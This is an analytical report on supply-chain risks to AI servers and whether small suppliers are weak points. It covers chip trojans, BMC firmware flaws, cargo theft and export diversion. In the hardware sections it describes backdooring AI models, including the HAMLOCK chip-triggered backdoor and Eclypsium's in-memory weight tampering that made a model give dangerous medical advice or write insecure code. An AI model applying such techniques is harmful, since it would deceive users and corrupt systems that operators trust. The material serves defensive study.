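# Supply-chain security for AI hardware: are small suppliers weak points, and would avoiding them make systems safer?

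## What goes into an AI server and who supplies it

An AI server is a computer for training and running AI models. Like any other server, it has processors, memory, circuit boards, network connections and a power supply. Its most expensive parts are AI chips, which are processors that carry out very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Cloud companies and AI developers install thousands of these machines in data centres. No single company makes an entire AI server. NVIDIA, the American firm that designs most of the world's AI chips, owns no chip factory and pays other firms to manufacture, package, test and assemble its products.

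NVIDIA's current system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, fills one rack, a cabinet of servers that work as a single machine. NVIDIA lists 72 AI chips and 36 general-purpose processors inside it, and Wccftech's *Here’s a Look at One of the World’s Most Complex AI Systems* puts the part count at about a million. In May, as production was ramping up, NVIDIA (2026) announced that hundreds of partners with more than 350 factories in 30 countries contribute to the platform.

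A failure at any of these firms can hurt the buyer, and security specialists classify the harm by whether it damages confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, so the theft of a chip design from a supplier's network breaches it. Integrity means that equipment does what its designers intended, so a chip or firmware (low-level software that starts a device and controls its hardware) loses integrity when someone secretly alters it. Availability means that the buyer can get the equipment and that it works when needed, which either an attack or a factory fire can prevent.

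Avoiding small suppliers makes buyers safer only if the small suppliers are also the weak ones, which depends on who the suppliers are. Buyers are commonly advised to avoid small suppliers on the grounds that they are the easiest way in for an attacker. Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026) applies this reasoning, familiar from other industries, to AI, describing the chain as "only as strong as its weakest and least visible link". However, a weak or less visible supplier is not necessarily a small one.

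### From chip design to data centre

Buyers describe their distance from a supplier in tiers. A tier 1 supplier sells directly to the buyer, a tier 2 supplier sells to tier 1, and so on. For a cloud company that buys racks from Dell, Dell is tier 1, NVIDIA is tier 2, the factory that makes NVIDIA's chips is tier 3, and the firm that sells chemicals to that factory is tier 4. A supplier's tier depends on the buyer, so the same chip factory is tier 1 for NVIDIA.

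**Design.** Engineers design chips with design-automation software, which lays out and checks billions of transistors. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA dominate the market for this software. Designers also license ready-made blocks, such as a processor core or a memory interface, because designing every circuit from scratch would take too long. Arm is the most important seller of processor cores, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026). Smaller design houses sell more specialized blocks. NVIDIA supplies about 86 percent of finished AI chips, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026). AMD is its main rival on the open market, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft design chips for their own clouds.

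**Wafer manufacture.** A factory prints the design onto wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) leads this business, with Samsung and Intel as the alternatives, and Taiwan accounts for 92 percent of leading-edge production. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns, using extreme-ultraviolet light. Five firms hold 70 percent of the overall market for chip-factory equipment, and five firms hold 90 percent of the market for blank wafers.

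These giants rely on a much larger number of other suppliers. Marciniak, drawing on the OECD, reports that chip production involves more than a thousand process steps and that some chips require as many as 500 specialised chemicals. Even a cheap chemical can hold up production if it must be extremely pure and the factory needs a long time to approve a substitute. Statistics on finished products do not always show how much production depends on the chemical's maker.

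**Memory and packaging.** AI chips need data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. Only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM, and NVIDIA buys from all three (NVIDIA, 2026). Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one part. TSMC does about 90 percent of this packaging, and other suppliers include ASE Technology and Amkor. Supplies of both HBM and advanced packaging are tight. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of the hardware behind AI video, cites estimates that the four largest AI chip designers took about 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic-chip production.

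**Substrates and glass cloth.** The finished package sits on a substrate, a small, dense circuit board that carries signals and power between the chip and the rest of the server. Two Japanese firms, Ibiden and Shinko Electric, are important makers. Substrates contain glass cloth, a fine weave of glass fibre that keeps them from warping as the chip heats up. A few specialist weavers, led by Nittobo of Japan, make the most demanding grades. Such a weaver may be five or six tiers away from the cloud company that buys servers from Dell.

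**Boards and the management controller.** The main circuit board holds the packaged chips, connectors, voltage regulators and minor components from many makers. Many of the supporting chips come from older production lines at firms such as GlobalFoundries and United Microelectronics Corporation. The board also carries a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that monitors and controls the server even when the server is off. A few specialist firms supply most BMC chips and the firmware that runs on them.

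**Network, power and cooling.** Switches, network cards and optical links connect thousands of chips. NVIDIA competes with Broadcom, Cisco, Arista and others to sell them. For power delivery and cooling, *FinanceHarness* (2026), a paper on automated financial research, singles out Eaton and Vertiv, both large companies. More companies supply power and cooling equipment than chips, and NVIDIA counted more than 20 firms showing chips, components and power systems for its next generation of data centres. A missing switch or pump can leave delivered AI chips idle.

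**Assembly.** Four large Taiwanese companies, Hon Hai (Foxconn), Quanta, Wistron and Wiwynn, build most of the servers and racks. Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Supermicro sell systems under their own brands. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) says that a few sellers dominate each of the main hardware segments, but that server makers also add thousands of cheaper mechanical, electrical and cooling parts whose origins are much harder to trace.

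**Freight and installation.** Carriers, freight forwarders, customs brokers and warehouses get the rack to its site, where electricians, pipefitters and cabling crews connect it. These companies range from global logistics groups to local contractors, and the large ones often subcontract to small ones. *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Vera Rubin racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle by July 2026.

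Nearly every supplier named in these sources is large. Small firms are more likely to supply what the sources describe only in general terms: narrow design blocks, speciality materials, minor components, local haulage and on-site work.

### How concentrated the supply is

Economists use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) to measure how far a few sellers dominate a market. It is the sum of the sellers' squared market shares, in percent. Squaring makes large shares count for much more than small ones. A market split equally among four firms has an HHI of 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a market with only one firm has the maximum, 100² = 10,000. US agencies call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated.

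For HBM, Akimitsu reports an HHI of 4,174 and a share of about 57 percent for the largest maker. If the other two makers held 22 and 21 percent, the squared shares would add up to exactly that HHI (3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174). Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated, here about 2.4.

Akimitsu calculated or collected the index for each layer of the AI industry:

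| Market | Leading share | HHI | Shares belong to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | firms |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | firms |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top one) | 4,174 | firms |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | firms |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | countries |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | firms |

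The index rises steeply from the cloud companies that buy the servers to the suppliers of the machines and materials used to make the chips. Where a source groups small sellers together, Akimitsu leaves their combined share out of the sum, so the result is a lower bound. The omission makes little difference for packaging, where TSMC's 90 percent share gives 8,100 and a single rival with the other 10 percent would add only 100. The index values are less precise than their four digits suggest, because several of the underlying market shares come from market analysts and change from quarter to quarter.

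Gallium, a metal used in some chips, needs separate treatment because its concentration score of 9,804 is based on each country's share of supply. The score means that the Chinese government could cut off almost the whole supply, but it doesn't show how many Chinese refiners there are or how large they are.

Market shares do not measure a firm's absolute size or how well it guards its network and loading dock, both of which a security-minded buyer would want to know. A firm of 40 people and a firm of 40,000 produce the same HHI if each holds 90 percent of its market. Akimitsu also cautions that a high share does not necessarily give a firm power over prices if new sellers can enter easily or the buyer is itself powerful.

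Market shares also don't show which suppliers a company depends on. ASML, for example, relies on a network of optical, laser and mechanical suppliers. Marciniak notes that two rival chip designers may use the same factory, packaging line and memory maker, so they are not necessarily independent sources.

The biggest gap in the data for the argument about small suppliers is that Akimitsu's tables don't cover substrates, circuit boards, BMCs, cooling parts, freight or installation. The best-measured steps are those where very large companies operate.

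### What public records reveal

A map of who deals with whom might locate the small suppliers that market shares cannot. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) built a large one from public documents in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They started from 36 developers of large AI models and searched Google for each one's partnerships, deals and investments, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract every relationship between two organisations from more than 13,000 documents, processing each document twice. When they checked 50 random entries against their sources, they fully confirmed 45, could not check four, and found an error in one.

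The map contains about 9,700 organisations. For their analysis, Cen and colleagues dropped any that appeared in fewer than three rows of the data, mainly to screen out the language model's mistakes, which left 4,520 organisations with 37,472 links. Hardware was the most concentrated part. Among 740 companies with ties in chips and computing, the top tenth account for about 85 percent of the recorded relationships. They also calculate an HHI of 0.054 for hardware, but it can't be meaningfully compared with Akimitsu's figures because it uses a scale from 0 to 1 and is based on counts of relationships instead of sales.

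The map has weaknesses as a tool for finding small suppliers, and its makers largely acknowledge them. About 80 percent of the links appear in only one document. Private contracts and most sources in languages other than English are missing, a serious gap because so much of the hardware comes from Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. Coverage is densest around the model developers, many tiers away from suppliers such as glass weavers. The filter that removes errors also removes any real firm that the press mentioned only once or twice, as is usual for a company with 50 employees.

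Other maps also focus on big firms. *A Systematic Approach to Constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Salkić, Fichtl et al., 2026) sorts 128 companies into 12 segments of the chip industry, then extracts risks from the annual reports and regulatory filings of five of the companies, including Intel and Infineon. Small private firms publish few such documents. NVIDIA's announcement of the Vera Rubin ramp-up mentions hundreds of partners and names 29 makers of systems, software and storage.

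Buyers may not know much more than the public does. Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre surveyed 18 workshop participants from 13 organisations and found that 78 percent had only limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain, though the sample is too small to show much about buyers in general. Companies can find out more about their supply chains. NVIDIA, for example, asks its suppliers which smelters their tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold come from, and reports that all of them answered, although this exercise traces minerals and does not assess security.

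### Four meanings of "small", and two claims

The advice to avoid small suppliers leaves open what "small" means. It could mean that a firm has few staff, low revenue, a small share of its market, or little power to do damage because its product touches nothing sensitive and the buyer could replace it within days. The European Union counts firms with fewer than 250 staff as small or medium-sized, and those with fewer than 50 as small. Here, "small supplier" means any firm with fewer than 250 staff, unless a study uses another definition. Marciniak similarly notes that no single measure ranks the largest firms across different stages of the chain, since revenue, factory capacity and control of an irreplaceable input are different kinds of importance.

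A supplier can be small in one of these senses and not in another. For example, an 80-person company that writes BMC firmware for several server brands has a small staff and little revenue, but its market share may be large, and its code has control over every server that carries it. A global logistics group employs tens of thousands of people but handles perhaps only a small share of server freight. A local workshop that bends sheet metal for racks is small in every sense. How much damage a supplier can do also depends on the kind of harm. The sole maker of a purified chemical can halt production without holding any of the server buyer's secrets, while an installer has physical access to the finished machine but is easy to replace.

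The advice to avoid small suppliers rests on two claims, which need different evidence. The first is that small firms leak secrets, deliver altered or defective equipment, or fail to deliver more often than large ones. The second is that a buyer who removes small suppliers lowers the total risk to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the whole system.

Small suppliers may well fail more often, but removing them could still increase a buyer's total risk. A buyer who drops a 60-person maker of power connectors has to get them from another firm. That firm might already supply half the rack, in which case its failure would affect far more than the connectors.

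## How chips, boards and firmware can be altered before delivery

To alter an AI server before it reaches the buyer, an attacker needs access to one of its components or to a stage of its production. That could be a block of circuitry that the chip's designer licenses, the factory that makes the chip, the assembly line that mounts it on a board, or the firmware that runs on the finished machine. Firms of very different sizes control these points.

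### Hardware trojans

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry, made during design or manufacture. It usually has two parts. The trigger is a small circuit that detects a rare condition, such as a particular value in memory or a certain number of operating hours. The payload is the circuit that does the harm, for example by corrupting a result, leaking a key or shutting the chip down. The chip works normally until the trigger fires.

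A rare trigger keeps the trojan hidden during testing. Suppose the trojan activates only when one particular 64-bit number crosses a data path. There are 2⁶⁴ possible numbers, so a tester who tried a billion every second would need almost 600 years to try them all. Factory tests look for random manufacturing faults, so they have little chance of hitting a condition that an attacker chose to escape testing.

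In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) of the US government's Sandia National Laboratories list what a trojan could do in a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of AI chip that NVIDIA sells. It could corrupt an AI model, steal information, or give the model a backdoor, meaning a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret sign. They also describe an attack that needs no altered circuit, in which someone with physical access to a server copies a whole model from the unencrypted traffic between the server's main processor and its GPU.

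### Licensed design blocks

Engineers at the chip designer can alter a chip at the design stage by changing its design files, as can the firms that sell ready-made circuit blocks or design software. How much an attacker gains from altering a block depends on where it sits in the chip. For example, a memory interface handles all the data that the chip reads and writes, while a temperature sensor handles almost none. A trojan in a popular block also ends up in every chip that uses that block.

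A trojan is unusually hard to detect here because the customer has no clean copy of the block for comparison. Reviewers can read the block's code if the vendor supplies it, but many vendors protect their trade secrets by delivering an encrypted file or a finished layout. Ramesh Karri, a hardware security researcher quoted in NYU's *Caution*, points out that nobody can patch a hardware flaw after manufacture. If a trojan gets past review, chip makers can sometimes switch off the affected feature in firmware, but the circuit remains. Karri has also studied, with Jason Blocklove and Hammond Pearce, how language models can assist hardware hackers. Such assistance could reduce the expertise that an attack requires.

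The worry about small suppliers has some basis at this stage, because specialized circuit blocks often come from small design houses. A firm of 30 engineers may design circuitry that ends up in a large company's chip. But Arm and the three large vendors of design software have the same kind of access, and their products are used in far more chips.

### Chip manufacture

An attacker inside a chip factory starts out knowing less about the chip than one at a design house. The factory receives a layout, a geometric description of every layer of the chip, without an explanation of what each part does. NVIDIA's recent AI chips have more than 200 billion transistors. The attacker would have to work out which of them matter, change the layout without disrupting the chip's timing, and get the change into the masks, the stencils the factory uses to print the pattern. Colleagues who check the same files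 and masks for errors would also have to miss the change.

The designer has the original layout and can compare it with the finished chip. The most direct method is to strip a sample chip layer by layer and photograph each layer. This destroys the sample, requires specialist equipment, and cannot prove that the other chips are unaltered. Engineers can also measure a chip's power use or timing without damaging it, but these vary slightly between unaltered chips too, so a very small trojan can go undetected.

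For leading AI chips, the companies with this access are TSMC, Samsung, Intel and the firms that make masks for them. A buyer who avoided every supplier with fewer than 250 staff would still be just as exposed to a malicious insider at TSMC.

### Two laboratory attacks on AI chips

Researchers have recently designed trojans for chips that run AI models. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits a backdoor between the model and the chip. An ordinary backdoor is entirely in the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, where scanning tools can look for it. In HAMLOCK, the attacker changes the weights just enough that up to three neurons, the model's basic computing units, produce an unusually high value when an image contains a secret trigger, such as a small red square. The model by itself still classifies the image correctly.

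A trigger circuit in the chip monitors the sign bit or the exponent of those few neurons' outputs. The exponent is the part of a stored number that sets its scale, so raising it by one doubles the number. When the trigger fires, the payload circuit raises the exponent of the score for the attacker's chosen answer, so the model outputs that answer.

Amgain and colleagues tested the design on four standard image collections. The attack worked every time on handwritten digits, traffic signs and a set of small photographs, and almost every time on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection. Accuracy on ordinary images barely fell, and the leading tools for finding backdoors in models missed the attack. The added circuits increased the chip's area and power use by as little as 0.01 percent. However, an attacker has to tailor the model to the chip. When the researchers used a conventionally poisoned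 model instead, no single neuron cleanly separated marked images from unmarked ones, so the chip had no reliable signal to detect.

That requirement makes HAMLOCK much less of a threat to AI servers than its success rate suggests. Amgain and colleagues assume that the customer gives a model to a hardware maker, which loads it onto a custom chip for a small device. They explicitly exclude commercial GPUs. An AI developer loads its own models onto NVIDIA's racks long after the chips have left the factory, and later replaces those models with newer ones. A malicious chip maker would therefore need an accomplice with access to each model's weights.

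Amgain and colleagues also call the trojan undetectable. They argue that ordinary chip tests would never produce the rare trigger condition and that power measurements would miss so small a circuit. Both arguments are plausible, but they did no chip tests, power measurements or other hardware tests to check them.

*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) describes an attack that adds no circuit. AI models spend most of their computing time multiplying and adding, and a chip's multipliers consist largely of adders. Each full adder sums three bits, and their order does not affect the sum, so an attacker can swap the input wires without changing the result.

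The order does affect how the transistors wear out. In the type of transistor that the attack exploits, the voltage needed to switch it on creeps up while its input is 0, and it becomes slower. Heidary and Joardar model the voltage at time *t* as

V(t) = V(0) ± manufacturing variation + ageing shift,

where the ageing shift grows with α × T, the probability that the input is 0 multiplied by the time in use. Swapping two wires can move an input that is usually 0 onto a transistor that already limits the adder's speed. Eventually the adder no longer finishes its sum in time, and the chip starts to produce wrong results.

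Each adder's three inputs can be connected in only six orders. For each adder on the circuit's slowest paths, Heidary and Joardar's program simulates all six, finds the most damaging one, and repeats the search until it has altered as many adders as the attacker will risk, since fewer changes are harder to spot. In their simulations, four years of use cut accuracy by an average of 51 percent for convolutional networks, which mostly process images, 26 percent for networks that process graphs, and 14 percent for transformers. The largest drop was 64 percent. These losses occurred even though the chip had a timing margin meant to absorb ordinary ageing.

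The smallest of the three averages, the one for transformers, is the most relevant to AI servers because today's large language models are transformers. The results come from a simulated grid of multiply-and-add units, similar to those in Google's AI chips, rather than from manufactured chips. Heidary and Joardar say the attack would also work on GPUs. But the method is crude. The attacker cannot choose which answers go wrong, and a data-centre operator who noticed failing chips could replace them, perhaps without learning why they had aged so fast. The attack suits someone who wants to damage a chip designer's reputation or wear out a rival's computers. Heidary and Joardar assume the attacker is at either the chip factory or a vendor of design blocks, so the firm involved could be very large or very small.

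Both attacks are laboratory demonstrations. As of December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a hardware trojan in a commercial AI chip. Amgain and colleagues acknowledge that incidents have not been widely observed in AI accelerators, but cite documented backdoors in other chips, including a military-grade programmable chip. That case is disputed because the manufacturer described the feature as a factory test function.

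The lack of confirmed hardware trojans is only weak evidence that they are rare, since a well-made one would be very hard to find. A better reason to doubt that they are common is that an attacker with the skills to build one usually has easier options, most obviously altering firmware.

### Board assembly and the Supermicro dispute

Altering a board takes far less expertise than altering a chip. Someone on the assembly line could add a component, replace one with a doctored version, or change the board's design files. Workers at the large Taiwanese assemblers could do this, and so could workers at the subcontractors that server brands use when their main factories are full. Some of these subcontractors may be small. Couriers and warehouse staff could also alter a finished board in transit, which is called interdiction.

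An added component is easier to find than a trojan because it is visible, and an inspector can compare photographs or X-rays of the board with the approved design. The comparison is still difficult because a server board has thousands of parts, and assemblers regularly substitute equivalent ones when supplies run short. A doctored part in a standard package also looks exactly like a genuine one.

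The best-known allegation of this kind concerns Supermicro, an American server maker. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported in *The Big Hack* that Chinese military operatives had added chips about the size of a grain of rice to Supermicro boards at subcontractors' factories in China. According to the article, the chips let attackers into the servers through the BMC, and almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, had received such boards. The reporters relied on 17 unnamed sources.

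Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story in unusually specific terms. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Supermicro hired an outside investigations firm, which examined samples of current and older boards and found no malicious hardware. In February 2021, Bloomberg published a second article, *The Long Hack*, which cited more than 50 people and extended the allegations to altered startup firmware and a compromised update site. Supermicro again rejected the claims, and Bloomberg has not retracted either article.

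The public record does not support treating the Supermicro case as an established example of tampering. Nobody has publicly produced an altered board, a photograph of a malicious chip taken from a real server, or a technical analysis of one. If thousands of altered servers had been in use at dozens of companies, at least one board would probably have reached an independent laboratory by now. The attack that Bloomberg described is technically feasible, and researchers have since built their own versions, but that is not evidence that it happened. Investigators may still have found something and kept it secret.

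Even if the story is accurate, it fits poorly with the advice to avoid small suppliers. Supermicro had thousands of employees. The alleged weak point was a subcontractor two or more tiers away from Apple or Amazon, and neither company would have learned much about it from the size of the firm that sold it the server.

Equipment outside the server also contains circuit boards. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the AI security firm Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) warn about the small industrial computers that run a data centre's power and cooling. They think security teams give too little attention to these computers, which come from a wider range of suppliers than server parts do. They also say that Chinese-made transformers have contained hidden electronics, but they cite only a broadcaster's news story, which is weak evidence for such a serious claim.

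### Firmware and the management controller

Firmware is the easiest layer to alter because it is only data, so an attacker doesn't need access to a factory. The attacker needs to get malicious code into the supplier's source files, steal the key the supplier uses to sign releases, or find a flaw that lets a device accept unsigned code. People with access to firmware code include programmers at chip makers, server brands and specialist firmware firms. Inspectors can compare the code on a device with the official release, and attestation can show what code a device is running. Neither check detects the change if the attacker altered the official release itself.

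The baseboard management controller (BMC) is the most valuable target for altered firmware. It lets an administrator in another building restart a crashed server or reinstall its operating system, so it needs more authority than almost any other component. Harris and Harris explain that it connects directly to the board's hardware and can read the firmware that links that hardware to the operating system. Security software runs on the main processor, so it normally can't see what the BMC is doing, and reinstalling the operating system doesn't remove malicious code from the BMC.

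According to Eclypsium's *Securing Supply Chains for GenAI Models and Hardware*, a backdoor in the BMC firmware of NVIDIA's DGX servers could control all the software on the machine, including the models, their training data and their results. Eclypsium is an American security company that sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in emphasizing the danger, but its basic point about the BMC's control over the server is widely accepted.

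Harris and Harris report that one Taiwanese firm, ASPEED, made 70 percent of the world's BMC chips as of April 2025. They add that ASPEED's chips are in every DGX server and are widely used by large cloud companies, although NVIDIA's Blackwell systems put the BMC on a separate module, which should make it easier to replace. ASPEED's share alone adds 4,900 points (70²) to the market's HHI, so the market is highly concentrated.

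ASPEED is nevertheless small by headcount, the most common measure. It designs chips but owns no factory, and it had somewhere between 100 and 200 employees in the early 2020s, below the EU's limit of 250. The EU definition also sets financial limits, and a firm that exceeds the one on assets must have annual sales of no more than €50 million. ASPEED's sales in 2024 were well above that, at roughly $200 million. Because its chips dominate their market, a buyer who applied the 250-person rule strictly would have to reject most servers.

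ASPEED shows that a flaw in a small firm's product can spread widely. In January 2019, a researcher at IBM disclosed that two generations of ASPEED's chips, as many server makers had configured them, let software on the main processor read and rewrite the BMC's memory. This was a design weakness, not sabotage. Harris and Harris expect that the Chinese government already regards ASPEED as a target, but they infer this from the company's importance and cite no known attack. They want the US government to fund alternatives and require a greater variety of suppliers, including for firmware, which would bring new and possibly small firms into the market.

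The most serious BMC flaw of recent years came from a larger company. AMI, an American firm with far more than 250 employees, writes MegaRAC, firmware that many server brands install on their BMCs. In March 2025, Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC (CVE-2024-54085) that let an attacker who could reach the BMC over a network take control without a valid password. The attacker could then install malicious firmware, force the server to restart endlessly or permanently disable it. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.

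Eclypsium confirmed the flaw in products from Hewlett Packard Enterprise, ASUS and ASRock Rack, and other brands also build on MegaRAC. In June 2025 the flaw became the first in a BMC to be added to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. AMI had released a fix by the time of the disclosure, but each server brand then had to adapt it for its products, and each owner had to install it. A company that bought from three server brands to spread its risk could have had the same flaw in all three.

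### Changing a model through the machine beneath it

In October 2026, Eclypsium published a report on what an attacker could do to an AI model after taking over the infrastructure it runs on. NVIDIA took part in the research, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026). Developers can check a model's files against a trusted copy before loading them, but once the weights are in memory, a component with enough privileges can change them without touching the files. Eclypsium calls this an "integrity gap" between the model the operator checked and the one producing answers, as quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026).

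*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) describes two demonstrations by the researchers. In one, they remotely changed a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking urgent care. Eclypsium says that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing. Coding assistants are another possible target. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) quotes the report's warning that a subtle change could lead a model to write insecure code, for instance code with a weaker check that a website is genuine.

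何 reports that two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings and that Eclypsium briefed the US National Security Agency. NVIDIA responded that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong protection of memory access blocks them. These positions are compatible because the demonstrations assume an attacker who already controls a privileged part of the machine. They show what that attacker could do to a model, but they do not show how easily anyone could gain such control on a well-defended server, or that a supplier has ever provided it.

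Geller describes the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers, as the easiest target. An attacker could break into it after delivery without a supplier's help, but firmware altered before delivery would give the attacker the same access from the first day. Eclypsium has a commercial interest here too.

### An accidental flaw that looks like sabotage

A single wrong bit can ruin a model even when nobody has tampered with the hardware. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) describes how University of Toronto researchers changed one bit in the memory of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, and reduced a model's accuracy from 80 percent to 0.1 percent. They used an effect called Rowhammer, in which a program repeatedly reads one row of memory cells and the electrical disturbance can change bits in neighbouring rows.

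One bit is enough because it can be part of a weight's exponent. In the 16-bit format that many models use, changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768. The model carries this value through every later calculation, and it swamps all the others.

This flaw results from packing memory cells closely together, not from tampering, and it appeared in a product from the world's largest designer of AI chips. To exploit it, an attacker must run a program on the same GPU as the victim, which is possible when cloud customers share hardware. The Toronto researchers also tested a data-centre GPU with high-bandwidth memory and found no such bit changes.

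NVIDIA advised switching on error correction, which stores extra bits so that the memory can detect and repair an incorrect bit. In August 2026, another group defeated error correction on the same type of card and then took full control of the computer that held it, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). A buyer could have acquired that card entirely from large, reputable firms.

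## Theft, substitution and tampering between factory and data centre

A finished AI server may pass through half a dozen companies before anyone switches it on. Its chain of custody is the documented record of who held it and when. Someone with a few hours alone with the crate, or a convincing set of papers, may be able to steal, swap or alter the server without access to a chip factory or firmware code.

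### Who holds the server on the way

Suppose an assembler in Taiwan builds a server for an American brand, and a data centre in Texas orders it. The brand may sell it directly or through a distributor, which is an authorised wholesaler. A freight forwarder organises the journey and hires the airline. A customs broker files the import papers, usually without touching the goods. For the last leg, a freight broker finds a trucking company, which sometimes passes the job to another. Ownership and custody can move separately, so a distributor may own a server that never enters its building.

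| Handover | Usual record | What the record can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Assembler to freight forwarder | Packing list with serial numbers | Whether the crate's contents match the list |
| Forwarder to airline | Air waybill | Anything beyond the number and weight of packages |
| Airline to importer | Customs declaration | Where the goods go afterwards |
| Importer to warehouse | Warehouse receipt | Who went near the crate in storage |
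| Warehouse to trucking company | Bill of lading, signed by the driver | Whether the driver works for the company named on it |
| Trucking company to data centre | Signed proof of delivery | What is inside the sealed crate |
| Data centre to installer | Inventory entry with serial number and rack position | Changes inside the machine |

Serial numbers are recorded mainly at the factory and the data centre. In between, the paperwork mostly tracks packages, so a driver can honestly sign for six sealed pallets without knowing what is in them. Comparing serial numbers on arrival catches a crude swap, but a server that has been altered keeps its original number, so only testing the machine might reveal the change.

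Theft, diversion, counterfeiting and interdiction exploit different gaps in these records. If a thief takes a server, the buyer notices because nothing arrives. In a diversion, the server goes to a customer who has paid for it but cannot legally have it. A counterfeiter delivers something other than what the buyer ordered. Interdiction, or secret tampering in transit, is the hardest to notice because the expected delivery still arrives, perhaps a few days late.

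### Theft

On 29 August 2026, a truck collected six pallets of NVIDIA hardware in Oakland, California, for delivery to Fort Worth, Texas. The load was reportedly worth $11.4 million (Brink, 2026, *$11.4 million in NVIDIA hardware vanishes during shipment from California to Texas*). The truck, which carried a food transport company's logo, drove south, stopped several times for hours, and disappeared in San Bernardino County, east of Los Angeles. Oakland police have confirmed they are investigating a grand theft, but they haven't confirmed the value or identified the cargo's owner, the trucking company or the driver. It is therefore unclear whether a genuine carrier's driver stole the load or an impostor collected it.

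Thieves often steal cargo by impersonating a legitimate trucking company. They break into the company's email account and pose as the company to win loads, which TechSpot's *Cargo thieves are staging car crashes to steal AI data center hardware* (2026) calls carrier-identity fraud. New York prosecutors accuse one ring of using impersonation to steal nearly $5 million worth of general freight, according to FleetOwner's *Verisk CargoNet supports Manhattan district attorney indictment targeting multistate cargo theft ring* (2026). Most American trucking companies are very small, so the impersonated company may well be small too. But its size matters less than whether the warehouse checks that the driver at the gate works for the company.

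Thieves also steal from warehouses. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand* that they took more than $7 million worth of NVIDIA chips from one in California in December 2024, a day before the chips were due at a Supermicro site. Cheaper parts are targets too. In April 2026, a shipment of 34,560 optical cables and 96 switch modules for data centres vanished between Mississippi and Texas.

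The total value of stolen AI equipment is uncertain. Overhaul, a company that sells freight monitoring, has counted more than $150 million in losses since it began tracking them, and says that such thefts have increased by 34 percent since 2024. *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* (Wilkins, 2026) reports an estimate of over $100 million since June 2026. The two figures are compatible only if most of the losses are very recent or the counts include different goods.

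CargoNet, which tracks cargo theft of all kinds, reported 26 percent fewer incidents in its most recent quarter than a year earlier, but more than twice the stolen value. The average theft was worth at least 2.7 times as much (2 ÷ 0.74). Thieves seem to be choosing their loads more carefully, but they still make mistakes. In September 2026, a gang stole two trailers from a self-driving truck company, one with NVIDIA branding, and found that both were full of sand.

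### Diversion to forbidden buyers

The United States has restricted exports of NVIDIA's most advanced chips to China since 2022. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers with NVIDIA's B300 chips. The defendants include an NVIDIA manager and two people from Supermicro (AP, *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China*, 2026). Eight face charges of breach of trust and forgery over the exports. The ninth is accused of a separate fraud against a distributor (Stan, *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*, 2026). *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) therefore counts only eight.

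Prosecutors say the group produced false papers stating that the servers would stay in Taiwan. But 74 reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and 8 through Japan and Hong Kong. Customs officers stopped the other 56, which the group had declared as bound for Japan. Some defendants allegedly set up a company in Japan and built fake websites to support the story.

The scheme also had to get past a check designed to prevent it, an on-site visit that company staff must make to any customer who buys more than eight such servers. Prosecutors call the NVIDIA manager, whom they identify only by the surname Chang, the "key figure" who authorised the release of the chips, and they want the maximum sentence of five years. Supermicro says its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of the two people, whom it describes as former employees. No court has yet ruled on the charges.

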